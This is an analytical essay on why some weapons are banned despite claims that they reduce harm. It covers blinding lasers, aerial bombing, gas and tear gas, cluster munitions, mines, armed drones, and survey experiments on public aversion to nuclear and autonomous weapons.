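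Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, gave two other reasons: blinding "seemed something that many people were uncomfortable with", and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Arkin's report that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons. But Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war. According to some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons without fully fielding one. It had sent prototypes to the Gulf War, where nobody used them.

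At least one American commander was uncomfortable with using lasers against people's eyes. In January 1995 American forces took experimental lasers to Somalia to help cover the withdrawal of UN troops. Their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, refused to let troops dazzle anyone with them, even temporarily. Marines instead shone a laser at the chest of a man in a crowd, which was enough to frighten people away. Zinni decided this months before the Pentagon had any policy against blinding lasers.

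### What the protocol forbids

Delegates in Vienna adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It has four substantive articles, and each contains a compromise.

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The phrase came from Perry's policy, and delegates disagreed about what it meant. The French delegation read "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The Americans said a weapon was covered if blinding was one of its functions, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write this into the text. The ban applies only to weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A laser designed to blind only people looking through binoculars seems to fall outside the ban.

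This line is harder to check than the one the 1899 rule drew for bullets. Human Rights Watch points out that some rangefinders and designators have nearly the same specifications as laser weapons, so an inspector who opens a laser may not be able to tell what it is for. Nobody in Vienna proposed a technical description of the banned weapon.

Article 1 also forbids states to transfer the weapons to anyone. Austria had warned that a member might otherwise pass them to a state outside the treaty, which could then use them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. As a result, a state may still develop, build and store blinding lasers.

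Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with any laser system, for example by training their troops. The original draft would have banned blinding "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that prosecutors would charge soldiers whose rangefinders had blinded someone by accident. The German delegation replied that delegates should worry more about soldiers losing their sight than about soldiers facing trial. The final text places the duty on states instead of individual soldiers.

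This left some doubt about whether a soldier may deliberately blind an enemy with a laser built for something else. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that the protocol prohibits all deliberate blinding. In November 1995 a US Army lawyer wrote that the parties had not made it illegal to blind an individual combatant. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996, adding that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

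Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral" effect of the legitimate use of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added the last phrase late in the talks, apparently to win over states that objected to Article 2. It makes sense for a camera, because the beam destroys the sensor and leaves the person watching the screen unharmed. With binoculars, the beam passes through the glass and injures only the eye. Doswald-Beck argues that this injury is not incidental, since it is the laser's only effect. That is the more natural reading, but Peters considers the exemption significant, and a government that wanted to use such a laser could cite it.

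Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200 "measured using both eyes". A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people see at 200. Read literally, the definition excludes a soldier who loses the sight in one eye but keeps good sight in the other. An eye specialist told delegates that the acuity scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a number so they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule, and one said its weapons designers needed it too.

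The protocol has no procedure for investigating violations. Austria had proposed that members at least consult each other about disputes, but negotiators ran out of time. All these limits helped get the protocol adopted. At a 2022 webinar held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Matheson recalled that the narrow scope had helped convince reluctant states.

### How the rule has held

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* entered into force on 30 July 1998. Mines Action Canada wrote in 2014 that the protocol had halted the American and Chinese programmes and that nobody had used blinding lasers in any conflict. Some evidence supports the first claim. The Pentagon cancelled several programmes, and Doswald-Beck found indications that Norinco had withdrawn its weapon from the market.

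The second claim is too strong, because several reports describe use before the treaty. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s and, according to McCall, later admitted using dazzlers in the Falklands War. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War. Neither case shows that an army fielded a weapon specifically designed to blind permanently, but people had probably already suffered the kind of injury the treaty was meant to prevent.

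Some weapons survived under other descriptions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reports that the American systems that continued after 1995 are "defined strictly" as electronic countermeasures, although nobody outside the programmes knows whether their original targets were sensors, people or both. The change of description suggests that developers recognised the norm, but it doesn't show that they made the lasers safer for eyes.

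Dazzlers spread as well. When the protocol took effect in 1998, Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* warned that soldiers could easily use dazzlers to blind people on purpose. American and British troops later took them to Iraq and Afghanistan. Vice's *How the US quietly field tests blinding laser weapons* cites a report that in 2009 an American soldier was blinded in one eye in a "friendly fire" laser incident and that three others needed medical evacuation from Iraq. Such accidents don't violate Article 1, but they show that a weapon meant to spare people can permanently injure them, including the army's own soldiers.

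Allegations of deliberate attacks are more serious but difficult to judge. In October 2018 a Ukrainian border guard saw a yellow flash while watching Russian-backed forces through binoculars. *Blinding weapons*, a page that collects such incidents, reports that doctors diagnosed a laser injury to the retina and that his right eye lost 80 percent of its function. Ukraine's border service called it the seventh case since 2014. Investigators would have to prove both who fired the laser and what it was designed to do. Because the guard was using binoculars, they would also have to address the dispute about optical equipment.

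Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reports that in February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of aiming a laser at one of its vessels. The accusation shows that governments expect others to condemn the use of lasers against people's eyes. But the ship would have broken the protocol only if its laser was designed to do permanent damage, and it is unclear how far a treaty on the conduct of war applies to a peacetime confrontation between coast guards.

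Larger lasers are now entering service for purposes other than blinding. In August 2026, the US military used a laser in Texas to shoot down three drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). The following week, the US Navy's top officer ordered that sailors get high-energy lasers as soon as possible (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). Article 1 does not cover lasers meant to destroy machines, but these lasers could also blind people, since burning a retina takes far less power than burning a drone. As more armies acquire such lasers, the norm will depend increasingly on how soldiers use them.

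The treaty's members have done little to address this. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said at the UNODA webinar that governments' fear of reopening the negotiations had made it hard even to discuss how the protocol was working. Another speaker suggested that members could take up dazzling at a review conference without rewriting the text.

### Low military value or stigma?

The weapon's low military value explains much of the outcome. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the soldier firing it may not know whether it has hit anyone. After interviewing people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons would add little for an army that already had accurate long-range missiles. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had a motive to describe the weapon as dispensable, but the long record of research without deployment also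 suggests that its value was low. States also kept their rangefinders, designators, dazzlers and anti-sensor lasers, so they gave up only a small part of the military use of lasers.

Low value is a weaker explanation for the cancellation of the LCMS, because the Army wanted about 2,500 of them and believed that Perry's policy allowed them. Civilian leaders cancelled the programme anyway, which suggests that they cared how the weapon looked to Congress, the press and the delegates in Vienna. Their motive was probably closer to embarrassment than to an established taboo, since Army lawyers had called blinding lawful and humane only seven years earlier. The cancellation was also cheap. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that the Army had spent $23 million on the weapon and planned to spend $17 million more.

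Most plausibly, the ban was possible because blinding lasers had little value, and public pressure determined when the United States accepted it and how far it went. Fear of facing enemy lasers also favored a ban. Together, these factors would also explain why the harm-reduction claim had so little effect, even though the obvious substitute for a blinding laser is the rifle, a deadlier weapon.

Documents could help distinguish between the explanations. If American planners wrote in the 1980s that blinding lasers were not worth buying, the weapon's low value probably came before the embarrassment. If they began to doubt it only after Human Rights Watch exposed the programmes in May 1995, their doubts may have been a respectable way to drop a weapon that had become embarrassing.

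Armies' rules for using dazzlers would also be informative. An army that accepts a shorter effective range, or forbids dazzling when it cannot measure the distance, gives up some military advantage to avoid blinding people. The evidence would be stronger if these limits applied to dazzling enemy soldiers as well as civilians at checkpoints, whom the army has other reasons to protect.

The best test would be a war in which one side already has suitable lasers in the field, would gain by blinding enemy gunners, and does not fear the same treatment in return. If low military value has been the main restraint, soldiers would likely start blinding gunners once it works. If stigma matters, commanders would likely forbid it even at some military disadvantage, and other governments would likely condemn any army that does it, including their allies' armies.

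## Bombing, gas, cluster munitions and drones

Armies gave up little when they accepted the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Aircraft, gas, cluster munitions and armed drones mattered more to the armies that had them, and defenders of each claimed at some point that it would spare people. Rule-makers banned bombing from aircraft only temporarily. They banned gas in war, including the mildest kinds, and cluster munitions, with a narrow technical exemption, but they did not ban armed drones.

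### Bombing from the air

Early attack balloons went wherever the wind took them. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) describes how Austrian troops besieging Venice in 1849 launched paper balloons carrying explosives. Some blew back and exploded over the Austrians.

Balloons had not become much more accurate by the Hague conference of 1899. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, recorded in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that a sub-committee first voted to ban forever the dropping of projectiles or explosives from balloons and similar new machines. Captain William Crozier, who also opposed the ban on expanding bullets, then persuaded the full committee to limit the ban to five years. Crozier argued that bombs from balloons might hit people with no connection to the fighting, which would not even help the attacker.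 But inventors might solve this problem, and the time limit left states free to use what they invented. (One early commentator wrote that Crozier had tried to make the ban permanent, but Holls, a colleague in the same delegation, reports the opposite.)

So the objection was contingent from the start, and the ban lapsed on 4 September 1905, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, France and Germany had steerable airships, and inventors were rapidly improving aeroplanes. *Peace Conference*, a news report from that August on Papers Past, describes a committee vote on Belgium's proposal to renew the ban. Thirty states supported it, though Germany did so only if everyone agreed. Five, including France and Russia, voted against it, and nine abstained. The committee also voted 21 to 8 for an Italian proposal that any balloon used for war must be steerable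 and carry a military crew.

The Italian proposal would have replaced the ban with a minimum standard of performance, but the final declaration did not include it. Instead, 27 of the 44 states renewed the ban until the end of a third conference. That conference never met, so the ban is still formally in force. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign it. The states with air forces would accept a limit on targets but not on aircraft, and the conference accepted France's proposed rule against bombarding undefended towns "by any means whatsoever".

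An airship that can steer to a city cannot necessarily hit a particular building in it. In August 1914 a German zeppelin attacked Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). German airships and aeroplanes later carried out 78 raids on Britain, and air attacks killed about 1,400 people there. Only the Hague rule about undefended towns applied, because the first ban had expired and Germany had never joined the second. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless describe Germany as attacking despite the Hague prohibitions.

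After the war, supporters of bombing changed their argument. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet expected attacks on cities to cause such disorder that the population would demand peace and wars would end quickly, and he did not claim that bombers were accurate. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's air force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to buildings. In 1923, lawyers from six countries drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, but governments never adopted them. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the 1907 declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". This was legally correct, because the declaration did not apply in a war that included states that had not joined it.

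A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restored legal limits. It requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. These limits apply to aircraft much as they do to artillery, and few people now argue that dropping bombs is wrong in itself.

The ban failed for reasons besides the promise of precision. France and Germany had a military reason to keep their airships, and they would probably have rejected a permanent ban too. But the expiry date made leaving easy, because a state that wanted to bomb from the air in 1907 did not have to break a promise or show that its bombs would hit their targets. If the delegates of 1899 had kept the ban in place until somebody demonstrated accurate bombing, it would have outlasted the airship and probably most of the bombers of the Second World War.

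### Gas and the demand for proof

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Only the United States voted against the ban. Its delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had yet made such a shell, so there was none to judge. He also pointed out that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel, and that navies now used both without hesitation. He thought it illogical to worry about choking men with gas when a navy could lawfully sink an ironclad at midnight and leave four or five hundred sailors "to be choked by water".

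Mahan wanted to wait for evidence, and the First World War provided it. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders, injuring or killing about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, although it had already fired gas shells, with little effect. *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation*, published in the Literary Digest that June, argued that gas seemed more painful than artillery wounds and that its effects lasted longer.

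Scharre and Lamberth put gas deaths in the First World War at about 90,000, only about half a percent of the 17 million people killed. General Amos Fries, head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought civilised nations should not hesitate to use gas. In 1932 James Mills, the service's former technical director, called it the most humane weapon in use because it killed only 2 percent of the people exposed to it, whereas rifles kill a far larger share of the people they hit.

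But the 2 percent depended partly on the victims' equipment. Gas killed few soldiers who had protective gear, but the first troops gassed at Ypres had no masks, and civilians would have had none either. Slow suffocation also horrified many people more than the number of deaths did. In 1925 governments banned the use of gas in war through the Geneva Protocol, even though the evidence Mahan had found missing now existed and partly supported the claim that gas was humane.

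The ban on gas was easier to keep because gas had low military value. Scharre and Lamberth think armies held back from using it in the Second World War mainly because they knew it would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. Price and Tannenwald give more weight to stigma, citing the fact that the United States did not use gas on the Pacific islands.

### Why armies may not use tear gas

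Tear gas is a better test of the ban, because police use it on crowds and most people soon recover. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals that cause irritation or disability that disappears shortly after exposure ends. It allows police to use them but prohibits armies from using them "as a method of warfare". Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, complained in 2003 that soldiers were sometimes allowed to kill a person but not to use a non-lethal agent on him.

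The first reason for closing the exception is that tear gas is safe only in small doses. Longuet explains that toxicologists measure exposure to a gas by multiplying its concentration by the time a person breathes it:

dosage = concentration × time

For CS, the most familiar tear gas, 10 milligram-minutes per cubic metre or less is enough to incapacitate half of the people exposed. Estimates of the dosage that would kill half of them start at 25,000, which is 2,500 times higher. For the nerve agent sarin, the lethal dosage is only twice the incapacitating one. CS therefore has a wide margin of safety, but a confined space can use it up quickly. If a mass m of gas spreads evenly through a closed volume V, the concentration is m/V, and the time needed to reach a lethal dosage L is

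t = LV/m

Longuet cites a calculation that gas from an American M7 grenade would reach the lethal dosage in under two minutes in a shelter of 10 cubic metres. In 10,000 cubic metres of air above a public square, the same gas would take a thousand times as long, or up to 33 hours. People would have walked away and the wind would have dispersed the gas well before then.

American soldiers in Vietnam used CS to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers whose size they rarely knew, so they had to guess the dose. A doctor there, Alje Vennema, treated between twenty and thirty people who had breathed high concentrations of it, and half of them died. The Army put CS into artillery shells and into bombs holding 36 kilograms, which could produce a lethal dosage within a minute near the point of impact. It also used adamsite, an older and more dangerous agent, with instructions not to use it "in an operation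 where deaths were not acceptable". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was meanwhile telling the public that the gases were the same as those police used.

A rule that allowed only safe doses would therefore have required soldiers to estimate something they could not see, and other armies could not easily have told when someone broke it.

Another reason is escalation. Longuet argues that using riot control agents in battle can lead to the use of more toxic chemicals, and the First World War offers some support for this. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, Germany fired chemical irritants that October, and Germany's chlorine attack came six months later. Germany feared that France would be first to develop an effective gas weapon. But both armies were also desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, so Germany might have tried chlorine even if France had not used tear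 gas.

The exception could also hide illegal weapons. Longuet reports that about fifteen states and manufacturers have worked on ways to spread riot control agents in high concentrations, and cites a warning that such programmes could conceal the development of chemical weapons. To prevent this, the convention allows only types and quantities of chemicals that suit law enforcement.

These reasons apply less strongly to police, who mostly use tear gas outdoors, on people who can leave and who have no nerve agents to retaliate with. The distinction is imperfect, since police can also fire gas into a closed room. The military ban also has a downside, since soldiers forbidden to gas a bunker may blow it up instead.

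The war in Ukraine has tested the rule. The OPCW (2025), which oversees the convention, confirmed in February 2025 that samples from near the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region contained CS. It had reported a similar finding in November 2024, and The Sun Malaysia describes a third later in 2025. None of the reports blamed either side. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the inspectors' task was only to establish whether the grenades had been found along the front, not where they came from.

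The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* (2026) reports that the Kremlin denies using such agents, but Chemistry World reports that when Britain imposed sanctions on Russian troops, it said Russian forces had openly admitted using chemical weapons. The official denials suggest that the norm still matters to Moscow, which has not revived the argument that tear gas saves lives. But RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* says that an OPCW finding alone is unlikely to lead many members to act, given the state of international politics.

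### Cluster munitions and mines that switch themselves off

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill a farmer or a child years later. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* records that defenders of these weapons wanted a limit on unreliability, such as a failure rate below 1 percent, instead of a ban. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigned for the ban, recalls that by then no state was really defending submunitions without self-destruct devices. The argument was about whether the newer ones, which had these devices, were safe enough.

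A 2007 report on submunitions that Israel had used in Lebanon badly damaged the case for an exemption. The submunitions were supposed to fail 1 to 2 percent of the time, but the researchers found a rate close to 10 percent, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) describes a French shell that held 63 submunitions with self-destruct devices. A thousand such shells would leave about 630 unexploded submunitions at a failure rate of 1 percent and 6,300 at 10 percent. Even the promised rate would leave hundreds because the limit applied to each submunition, not to the total.

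Some negotiators also pointed out that reliability was only part of the problem. In the record of the 2008 Dublin talks published by the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Spain distinguished the harm from submunitions that explode later from the harm of hitting a whole area, including any civilians in it. A self-destruct device does not reduce the second kind of harm, and if every submunition worked perfectly, even more would explode during the attack.

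The treaty did accept one version of the harm-reduction claim. Negotiators started from a broad ban and made states justify each exclusion. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) lists the conditions for the main exclusion. The weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic devices to destroy or deactivate it if it does not explode. Spain called the limit on numbers arbitrary. It was, but an inspector can count submunitions more easily than measure their failure rate in combat. When France signed the treaty, it withdrew its self-destructing shell from service.

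States that stayed outside the treaty could set a performance standard for themselves. According to the online reference article *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, the Pentagon pledged in 2008 that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent. It abandoned that deadline in 2017. The United States later sent Ukraine large numbers of older submunitions without self-destruct devices. Norwegian People's Aid says most states had considered submunitions of this kind unacceptable during the treaty talks.

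Two treaties set different rules for self-destructing landmines. A 1996 revision of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows armies to scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery if at least 90 percent destroy themselves within 30 days and a backup device ensures that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These mines still cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians while they are active. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans any mine designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it, however soon it would switch itself off.

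States began to leave these treaties in 2025. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* reports that Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March, the first time a state had left a humanitarian arms control treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026.

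The five states that left the mine treaty cited security concerns related to Russia's war in Ukraine, not safer designs. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had said that their forces needed flexibility to defend NATO's eastern border. The threat from Russia explains the timing, and safer designs do not, because mines with self-destruct devices already existed when these countries joined. The treaty had withstood the harm-reduction claim for more than a quarter of a century before these five members left because they thought they might need mines.

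### Armed drones and the rule against assassination

No ban was ever made specifically for armed drones, but their use in targeted killing conflicted with an older norm against assassination. In 1976 President Gerald Ford forbade US government employees to take part in political assassination, after a Senate inquiry had exposed plots against foreign leaders. Ronald Reagan kept the prohibition in a 1981 order. As late as July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly condemned Israel's targeted killing of Palestinian militants. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed six men in a car in Yemen, including a leading al-Qaeda suspect.

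The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the obvious reason for the change, and drones provided the means. American officials argued that killing an enemy fighter in an armed conflict or in self-defence is not assassination. Army lawyers had made that argument in 1989, long before anyone armed a drone, and it would apply equally to a sniper. Precision instead made the killings easier to defend in public. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, compared drone strikes to surgery in a 2012 speech. The phrase "targeted killing" also suggested that the missile would hit the right person and no one else.

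In 2013 Obama responded to concerns about civilian deaths by announcing that strikes outside war zones would require "near-certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. This rule addressed the contingent objection, that drones kill bystanders, but not the categorical one, that a government should not put people on a list to be killed without trial. The rule was self-imposed and easy to change, and the Trump administration loosened it in 2017. United Nations investigators criticised the strikes, but most allied governments said little in public, and their silence matters more than the strikes themselves on Deitelhoff's account of how norms decay.

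The claim of precision was partly true. In 2016 the American government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, using press and other reports, counted several times as many. Neither count shows what would have happened without drones. In 2013 the analysts Larry Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, drawing on Lewis's study of a year of classified military data, reported that drone strikes in Afghanistan had been about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties.

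The benefit of a precise missile also depends on choosing the right target. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike hit the car the Americans had chosen, but they had mistaken a civilian for a member of the Islamic State. The strike killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children.

It is harder to establish whether precision led to more strikes. The Bureau counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush and 563 under Obama, which is consistent with the growth in use that critics predicted. But in Pakistan the number fell from a peak of 128 in 2010 to three in 2016, although drones had not become less precise. Tighter rules, fewer targets and changing relations with Pakistan could all have reduced the number, and a larger fleet and a worsening insurgency could have raised it earlier. The figures are compatible with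 precision having made strikes more frequent, but they do not isolate its effect. A better study would compare similar suspects in places with and without precise drones, and count raids, air strikes and decisions to do nothing.

### The four cases compared

The table gives the main objection in each dispute, although people often held others as well.

| Case | Claim of lower harm | Type of objection | Exceptions | Outcome |
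|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | Better craft would hit only military targets; later, bombing would shorten wars | Contingent: balloons were inaccurate | The ban expired after five years and covered only wars between its parties | The main air powers refused to renew it; limits on targets came in 1977 |
| Gas | It kills fewer people than shells, and tear gas kills hardly anyone | Closer to categorical: no gas in war, whatever its strength | Police use | The ban has mostly held, with serious violations and tear gas in Ukraine |
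| Cluster munitions and landmines | Low failure rates and self-destruct devices protect civilians | Mostly contingent, but negotiators distrusted the promised rates | A few cluster munitions that meet strict design rules; none for anti-personnel mines under the 1997 treaty | Both treaties rejected the general claim; withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 cited security |
| Armed drones | Precise strikes spare bystanders and prevent attacks | Mixed: civilian deaths and killing without trial | Officials defined targeted killing as something other than assassination | No ban; the older norm weakened |

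The table is weak evidence that categorical bans last and contingent ones fail. Gas was also less useful than aircraft, which could explain the difference in outcomes just as well. The cases are also not independent, since the same delegates dealt with balloons, gas and expanding bullets in the same summer, and campaigners modelled the cluster munitions treaty on the mine treaty.

The choice of cases also favours weapons that people argued about in public. If a claim of lower harm is so persuasive that nobody proposes a ban, there is no vote or treaty to study. This might be true of guided bombs, and leaving such weapons out makes harm-reduction claims look weaker than they are. How successful a norm looks also depends on when it is judged. The attempt to restrain bombing looked like a complete failure in 1945 and a partial success after 1977, and the mine treaty looked much stronger in 2024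 than two years later.

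## What survey experiments show about public opposition

It is hard to tell from the treaty record whether people reject a weapon for what it is or for the deaths it causes. Researchers can separate these reasons in a survey experiment by describing attacks that differ in only one respect and comparing how people judge them.

### Separating the weapon from the deaths

An ordinary poll on whether the United States should ever use a nuclear weapon can't do this. Someone who says no may be picturing a destroyed city, and might say the same about a conventional raid that destroyed one. In an experiment, a computer draws the details of each attack at random. Some respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill few people and others about one that would kill a great many, and the same goes for conventional strikes. Because the computer draws the weapon and the number of deaths separately,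 the nuclear strikes in the survey are on average no deadlier than the conventional ones. The effect of the weapon is then a simple difference:

effect of weapon = average rating of nuclear strikes − average rating of conventional strikes

Any difference must come from the weapon's name or from what the name brings to mind, which researchers cannot control.

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, used this design with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. Respondents read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the US military was considering a strike on a factory making weapons for enemy warships. The computer varied four features of the strike:

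- The factory was Chinese or Russian.
- The weapon was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear.
- The chance of destroying the factory was 65 or 95 percent.
- The attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then chose one from each pair.

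The number of deaths and the chance of success both influenced approval. Respondents approved of 31.5 percent of the strikes with the fewest deaths and 16.3 percent of those with the most. They approved of 26.5 percent of the strikes that were more likely to succeed and 19.8 percent of those that were less likely to. Afterwards, 71.4 percent said the number of deaths had been very important, and 57.6 percent said the weapon had been very influential. Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most and the type of weapon came second.

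Their regression makes this ranking less certain. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points on the five-point scale, but replacing a conventional weapon with a chemical one lowered it by 0.73, and with a nuclear one by 0.91. The comparison depends on which levels the researchers chose, and a wider range of deaths might have had a larger effect, but the type of weapon was clearly more than a minor consideration.

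The table shows how respondents weighed their dislike of a weapon against fewer deaths. It sums the regression coefficients for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success.

| Weapon | Approval with "some" deaths | With "many" | With "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.06 | 2.55 | 2.19 |
| Conventional | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Cluster | 2.67 | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Chemical | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
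| Biological | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Nuclear | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.48 |

Respondents approve less of a nuclear strike that kills "some" people than of a conventional strike that kills "a massive amount". The same is true of chemical and biological strikes, though the gap is smaller. Fewer deaths raise approval of strikes with these weapons, but not enough to offset the objection to the weapons themselves.

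The number of deaths also has less effect on how people judge nuclear strikes. An increase from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowers approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points and of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. Approval of nuclear strikes was already close to the bottom of the scale, so it had little room to fall. Allison and colleagues also suggest that people already associate nuclear weapons with civilian deaths and pay less attention to the number they read. If so, the experiment has not fully separated objections to the weapon from objections to the deaths. A respondent who doesn't believe that a nuclear bomb would kill only "some" people is still partly objecting to the deaths, and a government with a more convincing case might change that person's mind.

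Respondents also gave up military success to avoid nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike had a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear strike had a 65 percent chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. Earlier experiments had found much less aversion. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that Americans preferred nuclear strikes when they were more effective than conventional ones. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino found that a majority would back a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Allison and colleagues point out that those surveys often offered only one alternative to the nuclear strike, whereas theirs offered several. The enemies in their scenarios also had nuclear weapons, so some respondents may have been avoiding retaliation rather than observing a taboo.

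To check this, the researchers asked respondents whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. About 87 percent expected one after a conventional strike and about 88 percent after a chemical one, so the likelihood of retaliation cannot explain why they disliked chemical weapons so much more than conventional ones. But the researchers did not ask how severe respondents thought the retaliation would be. Nuclear retaliation would be far worse than conventional retaliation, so fear is still plausibly part of the aversion to nuclear strikes.

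More than two-thirds of respondents strongly supported a ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than a third strongly supported one on cluster munitions, which most countries have banned. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and these answers suggest that a treaty does little to create public aversion in countries that haven't joined it. The same survey in Norway or France would show whether membership makes a difference.

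### Autonomous drones and the risk of error

Early polls found considerable opposition to autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that about 55 percent of Americans opposed them. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that in a December 2020 poll of 28 countries, 62 percent of respondents opposed using such weapons and 21 percent supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the poll.

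Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, disputed what such figures meant. In an experiment published in 2016, he found that opposition weakened when respondents read that autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives. He defended the experiment in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), writing that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because polls measure opinion before anybody has argued for the weapon and experiments like Horowitz's measure how much an argument can change it.

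Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the harm-reduction claim directly. In June 2022, 999 American adults read about a United Nations-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Its commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program for the other. Different groups read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and respondents then said which drone the commander should use.

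Only 7 percent of the group that read no risk figures preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers compare the other groups using odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, so 7 percent corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying these odds by the reported ratio gives the odds for the next group, and odds of o correspond to a share of o/(1 + o). The table shows the share in each group, calculated this way.

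| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds ratio to the row above | Implied share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone from about one in eight respondents to about six in ten, so most of the opposition in this sample depended on the drone not being more accurate.

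Concern about errors explains only part of this preference. Respondents who cared only about civilian deaths should have had no preference when the risks were equal, but about 87 percent of that group still wanted the human pilot. About a third of respondents kept this preference even when the piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may have had a categorical objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill. Others may have doubted the figures or read them carelessly.

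The difference between the first two groups also suggests that people assume machines make more mistakes unless told otherwise, though this difference loses statistical significance without the respondents who could not recall the risk figures. A separate survey of 300 other Americans provides more direct evidence. They read the version without figures and, on average, estimated the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. A claim of lower error therefore contradicts what most people believe, which may be why it has such a large effect.

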